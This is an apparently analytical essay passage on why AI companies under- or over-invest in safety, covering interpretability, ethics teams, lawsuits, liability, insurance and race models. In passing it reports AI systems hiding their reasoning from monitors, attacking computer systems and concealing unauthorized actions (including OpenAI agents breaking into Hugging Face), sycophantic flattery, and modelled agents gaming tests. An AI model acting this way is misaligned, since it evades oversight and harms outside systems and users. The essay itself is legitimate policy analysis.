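Interpretability was the clearest case of companies paying for basic safety research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes how the priorities of Anthropic's team shifted over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. It now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic science.

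The danger may have become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were computing at the time. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

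A less favorable reading is that a company has moved away from basic research because the results would take too long. A full explanation of a model might one day let its developer check that it has no hidden aims, whereas a monitor can only flag suspicious activity. Agent foundations research has nearly disappeared, which suggests that slow, theoretical work is declining throughout the field.

The evidence favors urgency and disappointment with the original program's results as the reasons for the move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One company's finances are a less likely explanation when two competitors have made the same change, although both face commercial pressure.

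Companies now pay for less of the long-term work. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well placed to do interpretability research, because much of it doesn't require the largest models. Leaving this work to universities would make sense if they had the money. It would work less well for research on how the newest models reason silently, which requires access to those models.

### Ethics teams and research on users

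Ethical problems such as unfair treatment and harm to children test the market argument differently from catastrophes, because people can already see these harms and many of the victims are users. If visible harm is enough to make companies fund research, they should be funding a lot of research on these problems.

AI companies' ethics teams have a discouraging history. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate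 office that sets its rules for responsible AI. Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which was concerned with catastrophic risks.

According to Strauss and colleagues, by 2025 almost only universities were paying attention to research on ethics and bias. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI, finds that "safety" and "risk" dominate the company's vocabulary while "ethics" remains marginal. This wording somewhat exaggerates the difference in coverage, because OpenAI's public articles discuss many different concerns as safety issues.

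Research on mental health is even scarcer. Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. The developers covered discrimination, offensive content and malicious use from early on, but rarely addiction or deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing. At the leading AI conferences in 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to users' minds and mental health, including two on addiction and none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, but probably not enough to make these topics common.

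Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations, which they describe as largely their own impression. Laws already cover discrimination and illegal content, and offensive text is easy to spot in a single answer. Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations and is much harder to measure. Helping dependent users might also mean encouraging them to use the product less, which a company has no obvious financial reason to do. Better methods would help if the main obstacle is the difficulty of measurement, but companies might not use them if the obstacle is lost business.

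Companies have done some research on how chatbots affect people. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with 981 people. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although this doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes research on how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. The company invited users to describe their hopes and fears about AI, and nearly 81,000 took part. It also shares data with outside researchers, who otherwise have little access to what people do with chatbots, but it decides which data to share.

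### The attorneys general's suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They say it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want product changes, penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

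Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI still has reason to take the suits seriously. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

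Customers, courts and the press have drawn companies' attention to harm of this kind. Customers acted fastest when they could see the fault themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days, after users complained about its absurd flattery. Protections for children seem to have resulted more from lawsuits and the news coverage of them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about a week later the company announced parental controls. Florida sued in June 2026, and in August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused these changes, because OpenAI may have planned some of them already. The experiment with MIT came before all of these suits, which suggests that a company may study a problem without legal pressure but take longer to change its product.

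Lawsuits against one company don't always make another more careful. Strauss and colleagues note that families had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to the chatbots and harmed themselves. Meta still went on to allow explicit romantic role-play with its own chatbots.

The eight states' complaints also go beyond harm to users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of creating agents that hack, and that some of them want courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI shows that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order could make a company pay for alignment research that few customers would ask for. But the states are suing under consumer protection laws, which fit a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice much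 better than a research model that no consumer has used.

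## Harm to outsiders, liability and insurance

A company that cares only about profit spends money on safety until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar. Damage to other people never enters the sum. Let *x* be the company's spending on safety, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the total damage and *k* the share of that damage the company bears. The company then minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*kL*,

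which means it stops when −*p*′(*x*)*kL* = 1. For society, the right place to stop is −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1. A company that bears a quarter of the damage therefore stops when another dollar would still prevent $4 of damage.

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. Each $100 million round of safety research halves the remaining probability. The first round prevents $500 million of expected damage, the second $250 million, the third $125 million and the fourth $62.5 million, so only the first three are worth their cost to society. If the company bears a quarter of the damage, the first round saves it an expected $125 million and the second only $62.5 million. It therefore pays for one round, which leaves the probability at 0.5% instead of the 0.125% that three rounds would achieve.

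### Findings that competitors can use

Companies would underfund shared safety research even if no outsider were ever harmed, because the company that pays for the research counts only its own gain. Suppose five companies each have a model like the one above, and each round of research halves the risk at all five.

| $100 million of research | Saves the company that pays | Saves the five companies together | Total damage prevented |
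|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $125 million | $625 million | $2.5 billion |
| Second | $62 million | $312 million | $1.25 billion |
| Third | $31 million | $156 million | $625 million |
| Fourth | $16 million | $78 million | $312 million |
| Fifth | $8 million | $39 million | $156 million |
| Sixth | $4 million | $20 million | $78 million |

A company that pays alone stops after one round. If the five companies split the cost, they would all be better off with three rounds, and society would gain from five rounds. Even the first round may come late, because each company would rather another paid for it.

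A company can keep its findings secret and try to sell a safer product than its competitors. This gives it a better reason to do the research, but the secrecy leaves the other four models as dangerous as before, even though sharing the findings would cost almost nothing.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works at a company that insures AI, expects this problem to be worst for exploratory research, because research on fundamentally safer designs has large costs up front and competitors can copy the results. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority. When the question also gave biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, just as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout concludes that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. However, the survey measured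 opinions about priorities, not what additional research would achieve.

### Making the company pay

Liability law can make a company take into account the harm it causes to outsiders. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its share *k* rises to 1, and the company in the first example pays for three rounds of research instead of one. The government doesn't need to know which research works, because the company has a financial incentive to find out.

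This requires the company to have enough money to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls someone who can't pay in full for the harm he causes "judgment proof". A person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000, since he loses everything in both cases. The same reasoning might lead an electric utility with $100 million to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then to spend too little on running it safely.

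If *y* is what the company owns, it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *L*).

If a developer worth $800 billion builds an AI that causes $5 trillion of damage, the company can lose at most $800 billion, or 16% of the damage. Spending another $1 billion on safety therefore pays for the company only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 800, while a reduction of 1 in 5,000 would be enough to justify the spending for society.

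The true share is probably lower than 16%, because much of a developer's market value is expected future profit, which could vanish after a catastrophe. Trout adds that young AI companies own mostly software and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that their staff can leave for competitors because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

Because of this limit, liability also directs safety spending toward accidents that the company could survive. The company would bear the whole loss from an accident that costs $10 billion. But a safeguard that reduced the damage from a catastrophe from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the owners nothing, because they would lose $800 billion either way.

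A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, as Shavell shows. Under this rule, the company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose proper care costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents $25 billion of expected damage. Under strict liability, the company would save only 0.5% of $800 billion, or $4 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the care. Under negligence, proper care frees it from all liability, which saves it 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion, more than the care costs.

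But a court has to know what proper care is. According to Trout, courts in practice compare a company's behavior with the best practice in its industry. If no developer has done the research that would make a much safer model possible, a court can hardly fault one of them for not using that research.

Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so $20 billion in damages would not bankrupt them. Trout thought that amount could bankrupt several AI startups, but his figures are from 2025, when he put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, far less than the company now takes in each quarter. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on competition,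 shared research and overconfident founders.

This is a good argument about accidents of the size Trout considers. He chose $20 billion because he estimates that private insurers could cover no more than that for one company. Damage of $5 trillion would exceed the assets of any developer, including the four giants.

### Delay, missing evidence and missing plaintiffs

Even a rich company may never have to pay. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, a dollar of damages due in ten years counts for 39 cents today. If victims can prove where the harm came from in only one case out of three, the expected payment falls by another two-thirds. These two effects would reduce the developer's share of the $5 trillion from 16%, the limit set by its assets, to about 2%.

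Victims of AI may often lack proof of what caused the harm. Even OpenAI would probably have missed most of its own agents' unauthorized activity without the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who catches an engineered disease is even less likely to learn which model, if any, helped design it. Trout gives the decline of American newsrooms as an example of a harm with too many causes for a lawsuit, since changing business models, online advertising and social media algorithms all contributed.

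A company may also expect the government to rescue it if politicians consider AI vital to the economy or to national security. But an accident could instead provoke a backlash. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hostility from the public and regulators hurt the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. A developer that fears such a backlash has more at stake than its legal liability.

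No one could sue after human extinction, so the prospect of paying damages gives a company no reason to prevent it. Liability for smaller disasters can still help if the same precautions prevent both. For example, containing an AI agent that might commit crimes on other companies' computers guards against both limited damage and a permanent loss of human control. But liability gives companies no reason to fund research that matters only for systems far more capable than those now in use.

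### Can market prices restrain misaligned AI?

Shavell's injurers are people or companies that decide how careful to be. AI agents also make decisions, and they may not do what their owners want. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) whether ordinary market prices would limit the damage.

In Pinter's model, each company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to a task that the owner didn't authorize, such as gaming a test of its performance, and uses the rest for productive work. It chooses *b* to maximize

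*m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the company's profit and *f*(*b*) is the agent's score on the unauthorized task. *X* is the total capacity that agents at all companies divert. As *X* grows, a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep given that risk.

Prices discourage diversion through wages. When agents everywhere neglect their work, companies need fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, and because the agent gives some weight to profit, it returns some capacity to production. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely, which lowers expected profit without lowering the agent's test score. Productive work then becomes less attractive, and agents divert more capacity.

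If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle into very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, where the common loss destroys 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of their capacity or about 87%. If they expect little diversion, profits stay attractive and they divert little. The opposite happens if they expect a lot.

Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to buy and finds three gaps between private and social returns:

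- Owners ignore that when all of them buy more capacity, wages rise and agents divert more.
- They ignore that the extra diversion makes a common loss likelier, which gives agents a further reason to divert.
- They ignore the higher probability of the loss itself.

In an economy with a single industry, all three gaps lead to too much AI capacity, provided the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In Pinter's illustration, the best amount is 14% below what the market buys.

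With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. If AI produces more electronic devices, the software that runs on them becomes scarcer and more valuable, and software agents may return to productive work. Pinter tested 27 variations of the agents' incentives. A small expansion of AI in one of the industries made people better off in 25 of them, while a small charge on AI capacity in both industries still helped in all 27.

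These gaps concern the amount of AI, not the amount of safety work. Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder, and finds that they don't necessarily buy too little of it. Better verification at every company raises production and wages, which makes productive AI work less profitable and partly cancels the benefit. The lower risk of a common loss may or may not make up for this. But in the one-industry model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. This supports the complaint that companies spend too much on capability relative to safety, but it doesn't show that their safety budgets are too small in themselves.

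Pinter doesn't settle how large these effects are. To get an initial impression, he asked four language models for realistic values. Their 12 central answers implied that agents divert 1–7% of capacity and that the common loss has a probability of 0.1–1.3%, but in two of the scenarios they supplied, that probability was about 68% and 83%. These numbers are guesses, and Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on what agents do. He also leaves open how agents would exploit information that their owners lack, and whether companies could discipline AI providers by switching between them. His model doesn't cover extinction, because the common loss destroys output and not people.

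### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for a danger before anything goes wrong. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of expected harm.

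The law has to require insurance, because people with little to lose have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 in Shavell's earlier example bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave to his victims.

Insurance can also make people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and charge careful customers less. For example, lowering the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to an uninsured person who stands to lose $100,000, but it takes $500 off the premium for $500,000 of cover. If the insurer can't observe precautions, customers pay the same premium however they behave and have less to lose from an accident. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes people who don't own enough, even if their activity would do more good than harm.

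An AI insurer could easily check some precautions, such as whether a developer monitors all its test runs. It would be much harder to judge whether the monitoring would catch a model that hides its intentions. Trout notes that insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login.

Insurance could add little to the amount a large developer is able to pay. Trout thinks private insurers could provide at most about $20 billion of coverage. With that much insurance, the $800 billion company and its insurers could pay $820 billion of the $5 trillion in damage, or 16.4% instead of 16%.

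Trout sees a different benefit, which is that insurance would give someone other than the developer a financial reason to inspect its work and to fund research that helps every developer. American car insurers already pay for an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout proposes that the law require a few leading AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. The law would also bar them from using insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. He expects developers would then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, especially if the government threatened to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer instead.

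Such cover would be expensive. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6–10% of the insured amount each year, and that the market would probably fail well before cover reached $2 billion. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Some of that might go to research, but an insurer can also reduce its payouts by helping customers win lawsuits. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court.

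Insurance has a mixed record in other industries. According to studies that Trout cites, it seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. American nuclear operators already had liability insurance, but it took the Three Mile Island accident to make them set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires them to belong to the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

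For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion it labels "absolute". AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI, according to S&P Global. It is still unclear how many policies will contain such exclusions, but a specialist interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects rapid adoption in most kinds of insurance.

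These exclusions mostly affect ordinary business policies and remove little protection against catastrophes. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly already exclude acts resembling war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance didn't even pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

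Losing insurance may make some companies more careful, since those that can afford their losses now have to pay for them. They may also demand safer models, or a promise of compensation, from their AI providers. But victims of a company with few assets may get nothing. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries more that businesses will delay using AI, and wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance.

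### Taxes and staged approval

A government could also tax AI according to the harm it does to outsiders. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and in the simplest case it makes a company act as if it bore the harm itself. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why such a tax can fail when developers are more optimistic than everyone else.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million from a new model. The regulator thinks the model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. The developer thinks the chance is 0.1%, so it estimates the expected cost of a tax on actual damage at only $100 million. It releases the model even if it has enough money to pay in full. Liability has the same weakness because it also charges for harm after the event.

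A $1 billion tax before release would stop this developer. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax based on expected harm may lead developers to test too much on real users. A developer that is sure of its model expects a trial to reassure the regulator and lower the tax, so it overvalues the trial. The regulator can't correct for this precisely, because it doesn't know what the developer believes.

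Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages instead. The regulator first either allows the release or orders a trial with a number of users it sets. After the trial, it permits full release or withdraws the AI system. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome because the developer's private beliefs no longer affect the decision. They note that financial regulators already use limited trials of this kind. Britain introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Governments have also confined driverless cars to particular areas before allowing them more widely.

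Staged approval also gives developers an incentive to fund safety research, because a developer that can't show its model is safe loses the revenue from it before any damage occurs. If the model would earn $10 billion, the developer has reason to spend up to $10 billion on the research needed to get it approved, even if its limited assets mean it would pay for little of the damage from a catastrophe.

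However, it will pay for whatever persuades the regulator, so the result depends on the quality of the tests. A trial with 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator can withdraw a model after the trial, which is impossible once the developer has published the model's weights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release that a regulator could have refused. Approval would have to cover training and internal use to prevent an accident like that.

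A tax collected in advance could pay for research directly. Trout suggests that the government might charge developers for insurance against disasters too large for private insurers to cover, and spend the money on safety. The government would have to set the price without a record of past losses.

### Does an externality mean too little safety?

Most of the economic models above count only the money a company could lose, but its executives and employees could also lose their lives and families in a catastrophe. Someone who believed that an AI model had a 10% chance of killing everyone would have a strong selfish reason not to release it. This motive is probably the best protection against the worst outcomes, where liability offers none.

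An executive's fear for his own life is a weaker motive for caution when the risk looks small. An executive who values his life at $10 million would demand only $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death. Even one who values it at $10 billion would demand $100 million, and the head of a leading AI company might hope to gain many times that. These sums cover only the risk to himself, not the same risk to everyone else. The motive also depends on his recognizing the danger, and Trout thinks founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Even if every developer means well, a mistake becomes more likely when many of them decide separately. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release it.

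Bargaining is another possible solution when few people are involved and they can negotiate easily. Those who would suffer from a danger can then pay to prevent it or make a contract about it. The five companies in the table could agree to share the cost of research, as nuclear operators did. But they would fund only three rounds of research, because nobody in the negotiation would represent outsiders. The billions of people whom a pandemic could kill can negotiate with a developer only through their governments.

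A more basic objection is that harm to outsiders doesn't always make a company spend too little on safety. Suppose a single safeguard costs $100 million and removes the whole $1 billion of expected damage in the first example. A company that bears a quarter of the damage saves $250 million, so it buys the safeguard. It spends the right amount even though other people would have borne three-quarters of the damage. The company spends too little only if further safety work would be worth its cost to society but not to the company.

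Competition can lead companies to spend too much on preventing safety faults that customers can see. In some of the economic models that Trout reviews, companies with similar products compete for customers by making their products safer, and end up spending more than the improvement is worth. AI may also benefit outsiders, for example through new medicines, and the developer doesn't bear the full loss when safety work delays those benefits.

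There is some evidence that worthwhile work on catastrophic risks goes undone. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had monitoring that could have given warning, but it didn't use it on the tests in question. However, the right precaution is easy to identify after an accident, and one case isn't enough to establish how much developers underspend in general.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that direct studies of investment in AI safety were lacking. Most work since then is theoretical. Tsoy models how AI providers and their business customers share the cost of safety training, Gan models how a developer divides its compute, and Pinter models how agents respond to prices. Anthropic has measured its own research compute, but only for one week. The best evidence that limited assets make companies careless still comes from environmental law. Trout reports that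 studies there have found a strong effect and that compulsory insurance can reduce it. A similar study of AI would compare developers' safety budgets before and after a change in their liability, but developers have not published the necessary figures.

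## Competition between developers and agreements to slow down

Suppose two companies are racing to build a new kind of AI, and the first to finish will earn $100 billion. Each can be careful and spend 30% of its research budget on safety, or be fast and spend only 10%. If a careful company finishes first, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing. If a fast company finishes first, the chance is 20%. Companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast company beats a careful one three times out of four. The table shows what a company can expect to earn.

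| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $47.5 billion | $23.75 billion |
| Company is fast | $60 billion | $40 billion |

In this example, a company earns more by being fast, whatever its rival does, so both companies cut safety from 30% of their research to 10%. Each then expects to earn $40 billion, instead of the $47.5 billion it would have expected if neither had cut safety, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 5% to 20%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The example assumes that both companies know exactly how dangerous their AI is, and it leaves out any harm to outsiders, so it shows that competition alone is enough to lower safety spending.

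The result changes if a catastrophe would also cost each company $250 billion that it already has, no matter which of them caused it.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $35 billion | −$16.9 billion |
| Company is fast | $19.4 billion | −$10 billion |

Now each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. An agreement to be careful would hold without penalties, as long as each company could see that the other was keeping it. Without that assurance, both may race, each with an expected loss of $10 billion. Quitting would be worse, because even if the remaining company had no reason to hurry, its 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would cost the one that quit an expected $12.5 billion.

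### Earlier models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams building AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level, which is the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe AI and 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If the winner's AI is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and every team gets 0.

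If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can afford a safety level of

lead/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the winning AI is safe only 10% of the time. Halving the enmity raises this to 20%. If the leader took more care than that, its rival would do better by skipping precautions and overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or giving them information about their rivals can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to hurry. The capability curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November 2026 might make the companies hurry if they have no agreement to slow down, although the curves would help to enforce such an agreement.

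Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem and argue that cooperation is easier under five conditions: companies trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if none of them do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. Adding the $250 billion loss to the opening example strengthened one of these conditions, the shared loss from a race, and that was enough to make an agreement stable.

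Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always so valuable. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead of one another. They therefore describe their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

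*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rival countries, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. It argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, because it sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race. The situation it describes resembles the second table more than the first.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers how the number of companies affects the race. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

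Each company can expect to gain from AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects to lose but races anyway "because other firms are racing," as Wioletta Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

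Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. It lowers the risk of doom if there are fewer companies than the critical number and raises it if there are more. A simplified race with invented numbers shows the same pattern. The winner earns $300 billion if its AGI is safe, and a catastrophe costs every company $100 billion. The chance of a catastrophe is half the share of resources that the winner puts into speed, so a winner that puts everything into speed has a 50% chance of causing one. Each company chooses the share that is best for itself and prefers money sooner rather than later.

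| Companies | Chance of catastrophe, very scarce resources | Chance of catastrophe, plentiful resources | Expected result per company, plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 27% | +$82 billion |
| 3 | 37.5% | 33% | +$33 billion |
| 5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | $0 |
| 10 | 37.5% | 40% | −$22 billion |

The number of rivals matters a great deal when resources are plentiful, but hardly at all when they are so scarce that nobody expects AGI soon. A company that hurries gives up safety for a better chance of winning now instead of letting the race continue. With three companies, a continuing race is worth something to each of them, and plentiful resources make it worth more because the result comes sooner. Each company can then be patient and spend more on safety. With ten companies, a continuing race will probably end in a rival's victory, with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Plentiful resources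 bring that outcome closer, and a company can improve its prospects only by winning first, so it puts more into speed.

Policies that restrict computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public AI project can help in some circumstances. A company that credibly commits to safety can help too, because its rivals should respond by slowing down as well.

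It is hard to tell whether the real industry has more or fewer companies than the critical number. In the simplified race, that number is two plus the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe. It is five with the figures above, but would be three if the loss were as large as the prize. A race between four companies could therefore be on either side, depending on the sizes of the prize and the loss, which nobody can measure. The trade-off between speed and safety is also less strict in practice, as instruction training showed. Trout expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but not catastrophes.

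### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

Competition can also delay the release of AI systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when two companies release systems that might be unsafe. Each company can release its system in the first period, which reveals whether the system is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. Releasing early wins a larger share of the later market, partly because data from users improves the system and customers find it hard to switch. The two systems are likely to have similar flaws, since developers use similar methods.

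An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead companies to release systems too early. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both companies' systems are safe and a 20% chance that neither is, and a private test would reveal which. Releasing a system untested costs a company an expected $1 billion, mostly in damages. If the systems are safe, the later market is worth $10 billion. The companies split it equally if they release at the same time, but a company that releases alone in the first period keeps 80% of it.

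If both companies wait to test their systems, each expects to earn $4 billion. If only one releases early, it expects $5.4 billion and its rival $1.6 billion. If both release early, each expects $3 billion. Both therefore release untested systems, although each would earn more if both tested them. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In some versions of their model, a company gains by releasing early only if its rival does too, so the fear of missing out is enough to start the race.

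Now suppose that private tests reveal nothing, that releasing first brings no advantage, and that an early release costs an expected $5 billion. The company that goes first spends $5 billion to learn something both companies need to know, and gets back only $4 billion, its half of the expected later market. Its rival can wait and earn the other $4 billion without taking the risk. So neither company releases, although an early release by one of them would earn the two companies $3 billion in total.

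In the model by Choi and colleagues, the outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. When that probability is fairly low, the companies may release too early. When it is higher, each may wait for the other to go first, which can delay release past the point that would maximize their joint profit. When it is higher still, neither releases, which is also what they would choose together. If a catastrophe would greatly harm the public, society is usually better off when both wait.

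Choi and colleagues also suggest that a company's share of liability for harm should equal its share of the benefits. A company that captures a quarter of the benefits as profit, with the rest going to its customers, would pay for a quarter of the harm. Under this rule, a company with no competitors would release its system at the right time, while making it pay for all the harm could delay useful products. But even a perfectly chosen share wouldn't stop two competing companies from releasing too early, so Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may be necessary.

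Developers learn from one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that every frontier company should act as if the same thing had happened to it. But a later release date would not have prevented that accident.

### Calls for common limits

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the development of frontier AI, by agreement or by law, to give safety work more time. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

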